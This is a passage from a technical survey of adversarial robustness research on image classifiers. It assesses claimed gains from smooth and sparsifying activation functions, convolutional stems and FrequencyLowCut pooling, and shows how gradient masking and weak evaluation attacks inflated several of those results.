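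GELU seems to have reached roughly the same robustness as ReLU with less training compute. The GELU network was also more accurate on clean images, at 67.38% against 63.87%. These advantages are useful, but they don't show how much a smooth function adds when the training attack is already strong. The number of attack steps may not fully explain the results, since a second step added only 0.6 points in the earlier study and the training recipes may differ in other ways.

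The gain varies even among networks trained against single-step attacks. Peng and colleagues used a fast training recipe to compare activation functions on ImageNet. When GELU replaced ReLU, accuracy under ten-step PGD at ε = 4/255 rose by 2.53 points, from 30.59% to 33.12%. Bai and colleagues found a gain of 6.79 points with the same function, dataset, type of network, number of attack steps and ε. SiLU added 3.48 points under the fast recipe, and 3.22 when Peng and colleagues introduced it after three other changes to the network. They trained the ReLU baseline three times and evaluated each copy three times. The standard deviation was 0.15 points, so chance is unlikely to explain gains of this size.

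The fast recipe produced a weaker ReLU network than Bai and colleagues' but a smaller gain, so a weak baseline can't be the only reason for large gains. *RobArch* (2023), an earlier paper by the same group, describes the fast recipe as 15 epochs (passes through the training data) and treats it only as a quick indicator. A ResNet-50 trained this way looks competitive under PGD but is less robust under AutoAttack than one given standard training. When Peng and colleagues used standard training and AutoAttack, their redesigned ResNet-50 gained 9.18 points. That network had a new depth, width, stem and attention block as well as SiLU, so the gain can't be credited to the activation function.

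### Gains of about one point on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, the gains from replacing ReLU are usually much smaller. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) tested networks with AutoAttack and another attack that targets several classes in turn. Replacing ReLU with SiLU raised accuracy under attack by 0.8 points, or by 1.13 points when training included extra unlabelled images. The other smooth functions ranked differently in the two settings, and the researchers concluded that ReLU remained a good choice.

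*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that thresholds features, but it also includes a like-for-like comparison of ResNet-18 networks with different activation functions. Under APGD with both of AutoAttack's losses, accuracy was 47.77% with ReLU, 48.54% with SiLU and 49.12% with GELU. *GmNet* (2025) reports a similar difference under PGD for ResNet-18 networks with a gating mechanism, with accuracy of 45.7% for ReLU and 46.7% for GELU.

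Other studies found no gain, or a gain that depended on when training stopped. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks against ten-step PGD and tested them against 20-step PGD with five random restarts. They evaluated each network at the end of training and at the checkpoint that did best on a separate validation set.

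| Function | CIFAR-10, best checkpoint | CIFAR-10, end | CIFAR-100, best checkpoint | CIFAR-100, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 51.06% | 49.25% | 25.91% | 18.81% |
| GELU | 50.15% | 49.31% | 26.33% | 21.56% |
| SiLU | 49.41% | 48.91% | 25.82% | 24.29% |

SiLU led ReLU by 5.5 points at the end of training on CIFAR-100 but was 0.1 points behind at the best checkpoint. Adversarial training tends to overfit, so robustness on the training images keeps rising while robustness on new images falls. SiLU prevents much of this overfitting, but so does stopping the ReLU network's training earlier. A researcher who compared the two networks at the end of training would report a gain that involved no masking but would disappear with early stopping.

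Singla and colleagues attribute the effect to the activation function's low curvature, measured by its largest second derivative, rather than to its smoothness. Leaky ReLU, which gives negative inputs a small slope, has a kink but also resists overfitting if its two slopes are close enough. LiSHT, a smooth function with high curvature, reached 22.48% on CIFAR-100 at its best checkpoint, compared with ReLU's 25.91%.

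Their CIFAR-10 comparison may be slightly unfair to the smooth functions, because they didn't use AutoAttack. On ImageNet, switching from 100-step PGD to AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of Bai and colleagues' ReLU network by 1.1 points more than that of their GELU network. A similar shift on CIFAR-10 would eliminate ReLU's 0.9-point lead over GELU.

Training settings can also affect which activation function performs best. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) tuned weight decay, a penalty on large weights, separately for each function and compared networks of many sizes on three datasets. After 100 epochs, smooth functions did not beat ReLU in most cases. In a second CIFAR-10 experiment, with 400 epochs and weight averaging, SiLU had a meaningful advantage.

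### Why the gain shrinks from nine points to one

The strength of the test attack probably doesn't explain the difference, since stronger attacks increased the gain in Bai and colleagues' experiment. The training attack is a more likely explanation. A single-step attack depends entirely on one gradient, so a smoother function should help it most, and both nine-point results come from single-step training. The CIFAR-10 studies mostly trained against ten-step or similar attacks, and several also helped the ReLU baseline with early stopping or tuned weight decay.

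The dataset probably matters too. Under AutoAttack, Peng and colleagues' full set of changes added 4 to 9 points on ImageNet but usually 1 to 3 on the CIFAR datasets. They changed several components together, so this is only indirect evidence about activation functions. The available comparisons also differ in more than one respect, so we can't reliably say how many of the missing eight points are due to each factor.

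### Functions that learn their shape

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, let training adjust the activation function. Their PSSiLU adds two parameters, shared by the whole network:

PSSiLU(x) = x · ( σ(αx) − β ) / ( 1 − β ), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

The parameter α controls how sharply the function bends near zero, and β controls its output for negative inputs. Setting β to zero gives PSiLU, and also setting α to 1 gives SiLU. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, with and without about six million synthetic training images.

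| Function | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, synthetic images | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-28-10, synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 44.58% | 53.67% | 45.98% | 59.27% |
| SiLU | 46.78% | 54.07% | 47.51% | 55.10% |
| PSiLU | 45.45% | 55.20% | 47.03% | 60.37% |
| PSSiLU | 44.70% | 58.21% | 48.26% | 61.96% |

RobustBench lists the last network at 61.55%, probably because the leaderboard uses the slightly larger ε of 8/255. No known attack has lowered that figure, and the leaderboard does not mark it as potentially unreliable. At the smaller ε, the network scores 2.69 points above the matched ReLU baseline, which is 59.27% in the table. The gain depends heavily on the setting. On ResNet-18, PSSiLU gained 4.54 points with the synthetic images and only 0.12 without them. On the WideResNet, adding the extra images moved SiLU from 1.53 points above ReLU to 4.17 below it.

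The gain may have little to do with PSSiLU's new shape. To prevent overfitting, Dai and colleagues penalized β during training, and it ended at zero, which turns PSSiLU back into PSiLU. With synthetic images, PSSiLU still beat PSiLU by 3.01 points on ResNet-18 and 1.59 on the WideResNet. They suggest the extra parameter helped training reach a better solution. Variation between training runs could also have contributed, and they list only one figure for each network.

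### Tuning the curvature

*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) reports a larger gain than most CIFAR-10 comparisons. Yu, Su and Zhu varied the curvature of three families of smooth functions in small steps. Robustness was highest when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, far above SiLU's 0.5 and GELU's 0.8. On a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, accuracy was 51.37% with ReLU, 51.69% with GELU, 48.08% with SiLU and 54.79% with the best tuned function.

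This seems to conflict with the advice to use low curvature. Both could be right if a gently curved function restrains the network, which would help when overfitting is the main problem and hurt when the training method already controls it. That would also fit SiLU's poor result on the WideResNet trained with millions of synthetic images.

The best function is PSiLU with α = 14, which never differs from ReLU by more than 0.02. Such a small change in the output seems unlikely to explain the 3.4-point difference by itself. The function more plausibly helps by changing the gradients during training, as in the experiment that smoothed only the backward pass.

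The gain could well be smaller on replication. Yu and colleagues trained each network once and reported the best setting from a large search, which favours lucky runs. But the three families gave nearly the same curve over most of the range, so luck can't explain the whole pattern. The baseline may also be low. RobustBench lists a ResNet-18 trained with the same method at 52.48%, and if that network uses ReLU, the gain over it is 2.3 points.

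The recent comparisons that isolate the activation function use CIFAR-10, so they can't show how much of the ImageNet gain remains with stronger training. A direct test would be to train ImageNet models with ReLU, GELU and a tuned activation function against the same multi-step attack, tuning each model separately and using several seeds for each, and then evaluate them all with AutoAttack.

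## Why did the gains from sparsifying activation functions disappear?

Smooth activation functions make the gradient a better guide to how the network behaves, while sparsifying functions tend to make it a worse one. Sparsifying functions are meant to erase the small changes that an attacker spreads across many units, by deleting or flattening some of the activations. This requires a cut-off, where the output jumps.

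### k-winners-take-all

The k-winners-take-all function, or k-WTA, which Xiao, Zhong and Zheng proposed in 2020, keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the others to zero:

φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest entries of y, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a layer has two units with values 3.0 and 2.9, and k is 1, so the layer passes on 3.0 and 0. If an attacker raises the second value by 0.2, the layer passes on 0 and 3.1. If the next layer subtracts the second value from the first, its result falls from 3.0 to −3.1. With ReLU, the same change would have moved the result from 0.1 to −0.1. ReLU also switches units off, but at zero, where "on" and "off" give the same output, so its output doesn't jump.

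A jump can occur wherever the set of winners changes. A layer with 100 units and 10 winners has about 17 trillion possible sets, and real layers are much larger. Not all of these sets occur near a given picture, but enough do to break the loss surface into tiny pieces. The gradient on each piece is exact and generally not zero, but it gives no information about the next piece, where the loss may start at a very different value.

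The designers reported 52.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* gives the result of each AutoAttack attack on the same network, and *RobustBench* adds a stronger version of Square Attack.

| Attack on the k-WTA network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.28% |
| FAB | 79.28% |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 39.99% |
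| APGD on targeted DLR | 32.34% |
| Square Attack, one run | 20.44% |
| All four combined | 18.50% |
| Square Attack, 30 restarts | 7.40% |

FAB found no adversarial examples. It relies more than the other attacks on a linear estimate of where the decision boundary lies, and that estimate is useless if the function jumps before the attack reaches it. The two APGD attacks did better, perhaps because their large early steps carry them across many pieces of the function. Square Attack did best, although it is usually the weakest of the four on ordinary robust networks.

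A random search can also get stuck on a jagged surface, which is why restarting it helped so much. The original claim was too high by at least 45 percentage points, and AutoAttack's estimate was too high by at least 11. Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which has no special activation function, keeps 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack at almost the same ε. The architectures differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a gap of more than 36 points makes a benefit from k-WTA unlikely.

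### Estimating a slope across the jumps

Gradient attacks can work on such a network if they look at the loss over a wider area. The one-input example from the first section shows how. Its base model had a margin of 3 − 10x, and the attacker could move x by up to 0.4. Now replace the straight line with a sawtooth:

m(x) = 3 + 5x − 0.15 · round(100x)

The margin rises with a slope of 5 on every tooth, then drops by 0.15 at the next jump. The jumps come every 0.01, so over longer distances the margin still falls at a rate of 10. PGD uses only the slope of 5, so it moves left to lower the margin and ends at x = −0.4, where the margin is 7. At x = 0.4, the margin is −1 and the model is wrong.

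Averaging the gradient over nearby points wouldn't help here, because the slope is 5 at every one of them. The useful information is in the jumps, which can be detected only from the loss values. As with SPSA on the rounding layer, the result depends on how far apart the compared points are. Comparing the margins at x = −0.1 and x = 0.1 gives the right slope, −10, but comparing them at x = −0.001 and x = 0.001 gives 5, because both points lie on the same tooth.

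With thousands of pixels, the attacker can use many random directions at once. Natural evolution strategies, or NES, is a standard method for this:

g ≈ (1/(nσ)) · Σ L(x + σuᵢ) · uᵢ

Each uᵢ is a random direction, n is the number of directions, and σ sets how far from x the attack samples the loss. Directions that lead to a higher loss count for more in the sum. The result estimates the gradient of the average loss around x, and that average is smooth even if L jumps. A small σ keeps the samples on one piece of the loss surface, while a very large one averages away detail the attack needs.

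Tramèr and colleagues took this approach in their 2020 study of thirteen defences. Their attack, which Yao and colleagues summarise as NES with more samples and a modified loss, reduced the accuracy of a different, adversarially trained k-WTA network to 0.16%. Adversarial training had therefore given that network almost no robustness, probably because the training attack followed the same useless gradients. The first section describes this case, in which a layer weakens both the training and the test.

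Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, repaired the original evaluation step by step. On 100 images at ε = 8/255, the designers' attack left 67% accuracy, APGD on cross-entropy left 35%, APGD on DLR left 28%, and the repaired attack left 9%. The repaired attack averaged the loss over 2,000 random points around each image, took more steps, and returned the best image it found. The original PGD code returned the last image on its path, even when an earlier one had already fooled the network.

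Because Pintor and colleagues made these changes together, their result doesn't show how much the averaging contributed. They also found that the repaired attack could still have improved on some pictures, so even 9% is probably too high.

k-WTA had a lasting effect on the standard test. It was the case that led the RobustBench maintainers to add the automatic warning about late successes by Square Attack, which lowered k-WTA's accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished. Pintor and colleagues objected that this warning can't catch every flawed evaluation. A layer that hides only a little of the gradient could inflate the score by a few points without giving a random search much to find.

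### MeanSparse

MeanSparse, which Amini and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a much milder function. It leaves the trained weights alone and adds an operator after the activation functions of a network that has already had adversarial training. The operator works on one channel at a time, a channel being the output of one filter across the whole picture. If the channel has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

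MS(x) = μ if |x − μ| ≤ ασ, and MS(x) = x otherwise

The parameter α sets the width of the flattened band. Amini and colleagues argue that small variations around the mean matter little for ordinary predictions but that an attacker can exploit them, so removing them should weaken attacks more than it reduces the classifier's accuracy.

In a channel with μ = 0.5, σ = 1 and α = 0.2, every value from 0.3 to 0.7 becomes 0.5. The slope is zero inside this band and 1 outside it, and the output jumps by 0.2 at each edge. If an attacker pushes a unit from 0.6 to 0.65, its output stays at 0.5. This could be real robustness, as with the rounding layer at ε = 0.33 in the first section. But if the unit moves from 0.69 to 0.71, its output changes by 0.21 instead of 0.02. The operator erases some small changes and magnifies others, and we can't tell from the formula alone which effect is larger.

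Its effect on the gradient is clearer. A unit at 0.65 has zero slope, so it contributes nothing to the gradient, even though raising its input by 0.1 would raise its output from 0.5 to 0.75. If the values in a channel followed a normal distribution, about 16% of them would lie in this zero-slope band when α is 0.2. The other 84% pass their gradients on unchanged. The gradient with respect to the image is therefore neither zero nor random, so checks for zero or random gradients don't detect a problem.

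The first version of the MeanSparse paper reported that accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 71.07% to 72.08% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 59.64% on ImageNet. Later claims were larger. With a stronger base model, the CIFAR-10 score rose from 73.71% to 75.28%. The CIFAR-100 score rose by 2.11 points to 44.78%, and the ImageNet score reached 62.12%. These would have been records on all three datasets.

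RobustBench lists a second result for the CIFAR-10 network, from an attack that uses both versions of APGD with BPDA. The CIFAR-100 leaderboard also lists a result from this attack.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no attack | 93.68% | 75.22% |
| MeanSparse, no attack | 93.60% | 75.13% |
| Base model, AutoAttack | 73.71% | 42.67% |
| MeanSparse, AutoAttack | 75.28% | 44.78% |
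| MeanSparse, APGD with BPDA | 73.10% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, the two MeanSparse networks appeared to gain 1.57 and 2.11 points of robust accuracy. With BPDA, these gains became losses of 0.61 and 0.42 points, a reversal like SODEF's. AutoAttack had overestimated the networks' robust accuracy by at least 2.18 and 2.53 points, enough to account for both gains.

AutoAttack already contains both versions of APGD, so BPDA is the only new element. The identity is the obvious substitute because the operator never moves a value by more than ασ. The unit at 0.65 then contributes to the gradient as it would in the base model, so the attack can push it towards the edge of the band over several steps, even though the first few don't change the output.

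The base models' robustness could be slightly overestimated too, but probably not by enough to restore the gain. On the CIFAR-100 base model, MALT found only one more adversarial example in 10,000 pictures than AutoAttack did. The MeanSparse figures are also upper bounds, so a stronger attack could only lower them. The losses are too small to show that flattening activations is harmful in general, but they rule out the claimed benefit on these two networks unless AutoAttack greatly overestimated the base models' robustness too.

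Both reversals also weaken the ImageNet claim. The reported gain over the same 59.56% baseline grew from 0.08 points in the first version to 2.56 later. An AutoAttack score is weak evidence for a gain of that size in a MeanSparse network, because AutoAttack overestimated such networks' robustness on CIFAR by a similar amount.

### Why the designers' own checks passed

Amini and colleagues had looked for gradient masking. On a ResNet-18 with α = 0.20, MeanSparse raised accuracy under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, from 57.37% to 60.30%. It also raised accuracy under an adaptive attack, which took the new operator into account, from 51.56% to 53.56%.

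The Square Attack result is the weaker of the two. On the base model, Square Attack left accuracy 5.81 points higher than the adaptive attack did, so the breakable images it missed amounted to about twice the gain it was supposed to confirm. The operator may also make the random search harder without making the network more robust. If a new square moves a unit within the flattened band, the output doesn't change, so the search gets no information about whether the move helped.

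The adaptive result is harder to dismiss, but that attack may also have been too weak. In a separate comparison of activation functions, Amini and colleagues found that ResNet-18 networks kept between 47.77% and 49.12% accuracy under APGD with both of AutoAttack's losses. If the masking check used one of those networks, its attack overstated the base model's robust accuracy by at least 2.4 points, more than the 2.00-point gain it attributed to MeanSparse. A weak attack can still give a fair comparison if it misses adversarial examples for equally many images on both networks, but we can't assume it does when only one network has the new operator.

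The checks also used a small network, while the record claims came from much larger ones, a WideResNet-94-16 and a WideResNet-70-16. MeanSparse may make a ResNet-18 more robust without helping these larger networks. The amount of masking may also differ between networks, since it depends on how many activations fall in the band and how much they affect the prediction. An adaptive attack on the record models would have avoided this problem, and RobustBench's BPDA result comes from such an attack.

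A researcher might understandably leave this out, because AutoAttack's gradient attacks still run on MeanSparse and fool the classifier on many images, so the score looks normal. On a layer that can't be differentiated, those attacks all fail, which forced Yao and colleagues to add BPDA.

### Channel suppression and the classifier inside it

Channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS) is a 2021 method that scales whole channels up or down according to their importance. It attaches a small auxiliary classifier to some layers to identify which channels matter for the predicted class. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) re-evaluated CAS in *CIFS*, which proposed a rival method.

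In a network like this, the attacker can aim at the final prediction, at the auxiliary classifiers, or at both. Yan and colleagues used a loss that mixes the two:

L_β = (1/(1 + β)) · L_final + (β/(1 + β)) · L_aux

Here L_final is the cross-entropy of the final prediction and L_aux is the average cross-entropy of the auxiliary classifiers. At β = 0 the attack doesn't use the auxiliary classifiers, and a larger β gives them more weight. The original CAS evaluation used the same β for the attack as for training, but Yan and colleagues let the attacker choose it. The table gives the accuracy of a CAS ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD at ε = 8/255.

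| Target of the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final prediction only (β = 0) | 88.24% |
| Mixture, β = 0.1 | 62.40% |
| Mixture, β = 2 | 50.62% |
| Mixture, β = 100 | 46.74% |
| Both auxiliary classifiers only | 46.55% |
| First auxiliary classifier only | 43.22% |

The same network without CAS kept 44.72%, so CAS would have appeared to add 43.5 points under a standard attack on the final prediction. With β = 2, which Yan and colleagues recommend for training their own method, the gain is a much more believable 5.9 points, and against the strongest attack CAS lowers the result by 1.5 points.

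In the first row, the CAS network was more accurate after a hundred steps of PGD than on the unaltered pictures, where its accuracy was 86.73%. That should have raised concern, because an attack should lower accuracy. It probably happened because the auxiliary classifier makes a hard choice between classes, the rest of the network mostly follows that choice, and the attacker can't learn how to change it from the gradient of the final loss. Results from a variant of the rival method support this explanation. When channels were assessed using only the most likely class, every picture that fooled the auxiliary classifier also made the final prediction wrong.

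Yan and colleagues had an interest in CAS doing badly, and they trained the CAS networks themselves. Still, CAS lowered accuracy under attack in each of their main comparisons. On 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures attacked with APGD followed by Square Attack, accuracy fell from 44.00% to 42.70% on the ResNet-18 and from 47.20% to 46.55% on a WideResNet-28-10. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the ResNet-18 fell from 45.81% to 43.75% under 100-step PGD. The WideResNet difference is only 13 pictures and means little by itself, but the large gain did not appear in any of these comparisons.

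The paper's own method, CIFS, scales channels by their relevance to the two most likely classes. It does not seem to have the same masking problem, because its accuracy stayed between 48.70% and 52.82% whichever part the attacker targeted. At the end of training, it beat the plain ResNet-18 by about 4 points, 48.70% to 44.72%, but the plain network had overfitted by then. When each network was tested at its best checkpoint, CIFS led by only 0.29 points on ResNet-18 and trailed by 2.14 points on WideResNet. As with SiLU on CIFAR-100, early stopping removed most of the advantage, which was unrelated to the test attack.

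### Activation Amplification and Attenuation

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* uses a module that strengthens some activations and weakens others. How much we can learn about a module like this from an analysis of obfuscated gradients depends on how those activations are selected, because each of the earlier methods needed a different attack.

If a module scales each activation by a smooth function of its own value, ordinary gradients should work well, and AutoAttack is a reasonable first test. If the module ranks activations, as k-WTA does, the attacker should estimate the slope from loss values over a wide enough area. If it applies a threshold, as MeanSparse does, the attacker should use BPDA through the real module, with the same attack budget used on the base model. If auxiliary classifiers control the scaling, the attacker should also target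 each of them directly and separately, because attacking both of CAS's auxiliary classifiers at once left accuracy 3.3 points higher than attacking the first alone.

Square Attack and adversarial examples transferred from the base model are always useful additions, but they can't replace an adaptive attack matched to the architecture change. The MeanSparse results show that testing a claimed gain of about two points requires, at minimum, running the adaptive attack on the network that got the claimed score. The attack must also be at least as strong on the base model as the best standard attack.

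## Which gains from stems, front ends and pooling held up?

Stems, front ends and pooling layers determine how an image enters the network and how the network shrinks it, and every gradient an attack uses passes through them. The best-supported gain in this group comes from replacing a patch stem with a convolutional one. The clearest failure is a small denoising network placed in front of the classifier. It hid the gradient almost completely, although it has none of the parts that usually cause masking.

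### Patch stems and convolutional stems

A vision transformer (ViT) usually begins with a patch stem, which cuts the image into separate 16 × 16 pixel squares and turns each into a list of features with one matrix multiplication. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, begins the same way but with 4 × 4 pixel squares.

A convolutional stem shrinks the image to the same size in stages. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) gave their ViTs a stem of four convolutional layers. Each layer slides small overlapping filters across its input, halving the width and height, and then applies normalisation and a GELU. ConvNeXt needs only two such layers. The new stem adds 0.1% to the parameter count of the smallest ConvNeXt and 3.3% to that of the smallest ViT, so the extra parameters are unlikely to explain much of any gain.

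They trained each pair of networks on ImageNet against two-step APGD at ε = 4/255 under the ℓ∞ bound. Then they ran AutoAttack on 5,000 pictures under three threat models, two of which the training had never used:

- **ℓ2:** the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes may not exceed 2.
- **ℓ1:** the sum of the absolute pixel changes may not exceed 75.

These images have 150,528 pixel values, and changing each by 4/255 would give an ℓ1 total of about 2,360. An ℓ1 attacker therefore has to concentrate on far fewer pixels but can change each one much more.

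| Network | ℓ∞ accuracy with patch stem | Change under ℓ∞ | Change under ℓ2 | Change under ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.6% | +0.9 | +10.4 | +9.6 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 44.2% | +1.7 | +12.6 | +13.0 |
| ViT-S | 44.0% | +4.0 | +12.9 | +11.6 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 52.3% | +0.1 | +7.0 | +6.1 |
| ViT-M | 47.2% | +1.6 | +1.5 | −1.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 54.3% | 0.0 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| ViT-B | 50.0% | +2.6 | +2.2 | −1.9 |
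| InternImage-T | 47.0% | 0.0 | +1.3 | +1.4 |

The first three networks trained for 300 epochs and the rest for 50. Isotropic ConvNeXt has a ViT's layout but uses convolutions. InternImage already has a convolutional stem, so the researchers made the opposite change and replaced it with a patch stem.

Under ℓ∞, the gain is consistent for ViTs and close to zero for the larger ConvNeXts, at five images or fewer. Singh and colleagues also compared the two stems in the three smallest networks under four versions of the training recipe. The convolutional stem did better under ℓ∞ in all 12 comparisons, by 0.5 to 5.2 points. A single one-point difference could easily be luck, but 12 results in the same direction are hard to explain that way, even though the comparisons share some starting weights.

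In the paper's main result, the best small network reached 50.2%, compared with 44.4% for an earlier ConvNeXt-T by another group. The stem accounts for only about 0.9 of those 5.8 points. Most of the rest came from starting with a well-trained ordinary classifier, using heavier data augmentation and training for longer.

Pre-training also affects the comparison between stems. When ConvNeXt-T's new convolutional stem started from random weights and the rest of the network from pre-trained ones, ℓ∞ accuracy was 46.2%, slightly below the patch stem's 46.5%. It rose to 47.5% when the whole network first had 100 epochs of ordinary training. Two results suggest that this extra training did not give the convolutional stem an unfair advantage. After it, the networks with convolutional stems were 0.5 to 1.1 points less accurate on clean images than their patch-stem counterparts. The convolutional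 stem also helped, by 0.5 to 2.6 points, when every network started from random weights.

### Do gains under untrained threat models rule out masking?

The large ℓ1 and ℓ2 gains are evidence against only some kinds of masking. A network can learn to defeat the attack it trains on, as Tramèr and colleagues' ImageNet network did with a single-step attack, and that may not help it against other attacks. These networks never trained on ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks, so they couldn't have learned to defeat them specifically. But a stem that spoiled the gradient would probably raise measured accuracy under all three threat models, because AutoAttack's gradient attacks differentiate the same network under each one and differ mainly in how they turn the gradient into a step.

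The uneven pattern of gains is better evidence against masking. On ViT-B, the convolutional stem raised ℓ∞ accuracy by 2.6 points and lowered ℓ1 accuracy by 1.9. A masked gradient should have weakened both attacks, which would have raised both accuracies. On ConvNeXt-S, ℓ2 accuracy rose by 7 points while ℓ∞ accuracy barely changed. Masking could produce these results only if it interfered with some attacks but not with others that use the same gradient.

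It is less clear why the stem helps, and Singh and colleagues leave the question open. In one set of ConvNeXt-T experiments, they kept two convolutional layers and reduced only the width of the first layer's filters, from 7 pixels to 5 and then 3. Accuracy under ℓ2 rose from 38.8% to 44.2% and then 47.8%, while accuracy under ℓ∞ fell from 47.6% to 46.2%. These results suggest that small filters protect against concentrated changes. But the difference between the two smaller widths became negligible once both networks had ordinary pre-training, and on ViT-S, a stem with 7-pixel filters in both layers still raised ℓ2 accuracy from 37.4% to 46.2%.

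### Pooling and aliasing

After the stem, networks keep shrinking their feature maps with pooling layers or with convolutions that move two positions at a time. Suppose a row of features is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Keeping every second value gives 1, 1, 1, but starting one position later gives 0, 0, 0. Either way, the fine pattern becomes a flat area, an effect called aliasing. An attacker could exploit this by adding a ripple that alternates between +0.03 and −0.03 across the row. The ripple averages to zero, but keeping every second value turns it into a uniform change of +0.03.

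A map that keeps every second value can represent only patterns that take more than four of the original positions to repeat. Older methods blur the map before shrinking it, which weakens the faster patterns without removing them completely. Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, remove them exactly:

1. Apply a Fourier transform, which rewrites the feature map as a sum of waves.
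2. Keep only the waves that are slow enough for the smaller map. For a 32 × 32 map, these are the central 16 × 16 block of coefficients.
3. Transform back, which gives a 16 × 16 map.

With FrequencyLowCut (FLC) pooling, the alternating row becomes a constant 0.5 wherever the sampling starts, and the attacker's ripple disappears. All three steps are linear, so the layer has no thresholds or jumps. It blocks the gradient for fast waves, but those waves don't affect its output, so an attack loses nothing by ignoring them. MeanSparse is different because its zero slopes hide changes that do affect the output once they become slightly larger.

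### A gain over a base model that masks its gradients

Removing aliasing does little for robustness by itself. On CIFAR-10 networks without adversarial training, FLC pooling raised accuracy under PGD at ε = 1/255 only from 7.15% to 10.00%. The main claim for FLC pooling is about single-step adversarial training, which takes little compute but is prone to catastrophic overfitting: the network stays accurate under the single-step attack it trains on but loses nearly all its accuracy under PGD. Grabinski and colleagues found that aliasing increased when catastrophic overfitting occurred, and predicted that a network without aliasing would avoid it.

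The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with single-step training, attacked at ε = 8/255.

| Pooling | No attack | Single step | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (base model) | 90.81% | 90.37% | 0.16% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with early stopping | 82.88% | 61.71% | 11.82% | 3.76% |
| Blur | 86.24% | 78.36% | 1.33% | 0.06% |
| Wavelet | 85.02% | 64.16% | 12.13% | 5.92% |
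| FLC | 84.81% | 58.25% | 38.41% | 36.69% |

Here the base model is the one with gradient masking. Its gradient at the original picture is so misleading that a single-step attack fails on almost every picture, yet AutoAttack succeeds on all of them. FLC pooling seems to lower robust accuracy by 32 points under the single-step attack but raises it by 36.69 points under AutoAttack. Because the base model's true robust accuracy is zero, that gain could be false only if AutoAttack had missed nearly all of the FLC network's adversarial examples. The linear pooling step gives no reason to expect that, and the network's robust accuracy was only 1.7 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, a normal gap for an adversarially trained network.

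However, most of this gain comes from avoiding a failure that multi-step training also avoids. In the paper's comparison of training times, an ordinary network trained with PGD kept 40.35% accuracy, compared with 38.41% for FLC pooling. (The column is headed AutoAttack, but the FLC figure matches the PGD result above, so both figures are probably accuracy under PGD.) FLC pooling was slightly less robust but trained more than three times faster, at 34.5 seconds per epoch compared with 115.4. As with GELU on ImageNet, a large gain under single-step training may be weak evidence of a gain under stronger training.

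CIFAR-100 is a fairer test of the layer because the ordinary network did not collapse there. FLC pooling raised accuracy from 15.41% to 19.83% under PGD and from 11.13% to 15.40% under AutoAttack. The gain therefore stayed above four points under AutoAttack, the stronger attack. Wavelet pooling, the best alternative, reached 13.76% under AutoAttack, 1.6 points below FLC pooling.

On CIFAR-100, a model with adaptive blur pooling kept 18.68% accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts but only 9.77% under a single-step attack. The single-step attack should be the weaker one, so either the model's gradients were misleading or one of the figures is wrong.

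### Problems with the other FLC results

On CINIC-10, a larger dataset of pictures similar to those in CIFAR, the FLC network kept 49.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, 36.28% under PGD and 38.39% under a single gradient step. AutoAttack includes two versions of APGD, so it should reduce accuracy at least as much as a single step does. Grabinski and colleagues suggest that AutoAttack's settings suit the CIFAR datasets better. That seems unlikely to explain such a large gap between such similar datasets, and an error in the attack's setup is at least as plausible.

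The PGD result is also an upper bound, so true robust accuracy on CINIC-10 is at most 36.28%. The apparent gain also depends on the attack. FLC pooling gained 18.9 points over the ordinary network with early stopping under AutoAttack, but only 8.7 under PGD.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with FLC pooling and single-step training had 27.29% robust accuracy, compared with 26.24% for an earlier single-step network listed on RobustBench. The two networks were trained differently, and their accuracy on clean pictures differed by about 8 points, so the one-point gap can't be credited to the pooling layer. It's also unclear which attack produced the new figure, because the table's caption refers to AutoAttack and its column heading to PGD. The RobustBench figures come from AutoAttack, so if the FLC network was tested only with PGD, the difference in attacks could easily account for the whole gap.

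The black-box checks add little evidence. The separate Square Attack test used ε = 1/255, an eighth of the usual bound. The FLC network passes the transfer check, but only because perturbations transferred from the two ordinary networks hardly affect it. Its accuracy stayed above 80% under those perturbations, compared with 36.69% under AutoAttack.

FLC pooling's sharp cut-off also leaves ripples beside edges in the feature map, an effect called ringing. A successor called ASAP (aliasing and sinc artifact-free pooling) removes these ripples as well. As with FLC pooling, the evidence for robustness comes from the layer's own designers, who report that it makes networks more stable under attack and common image corruptions. The most useful independent test would compare either layer with ordinary pooling under multi-step training, using the full AutoAttack ensemble on both networks.

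### The first layer as a noise filter

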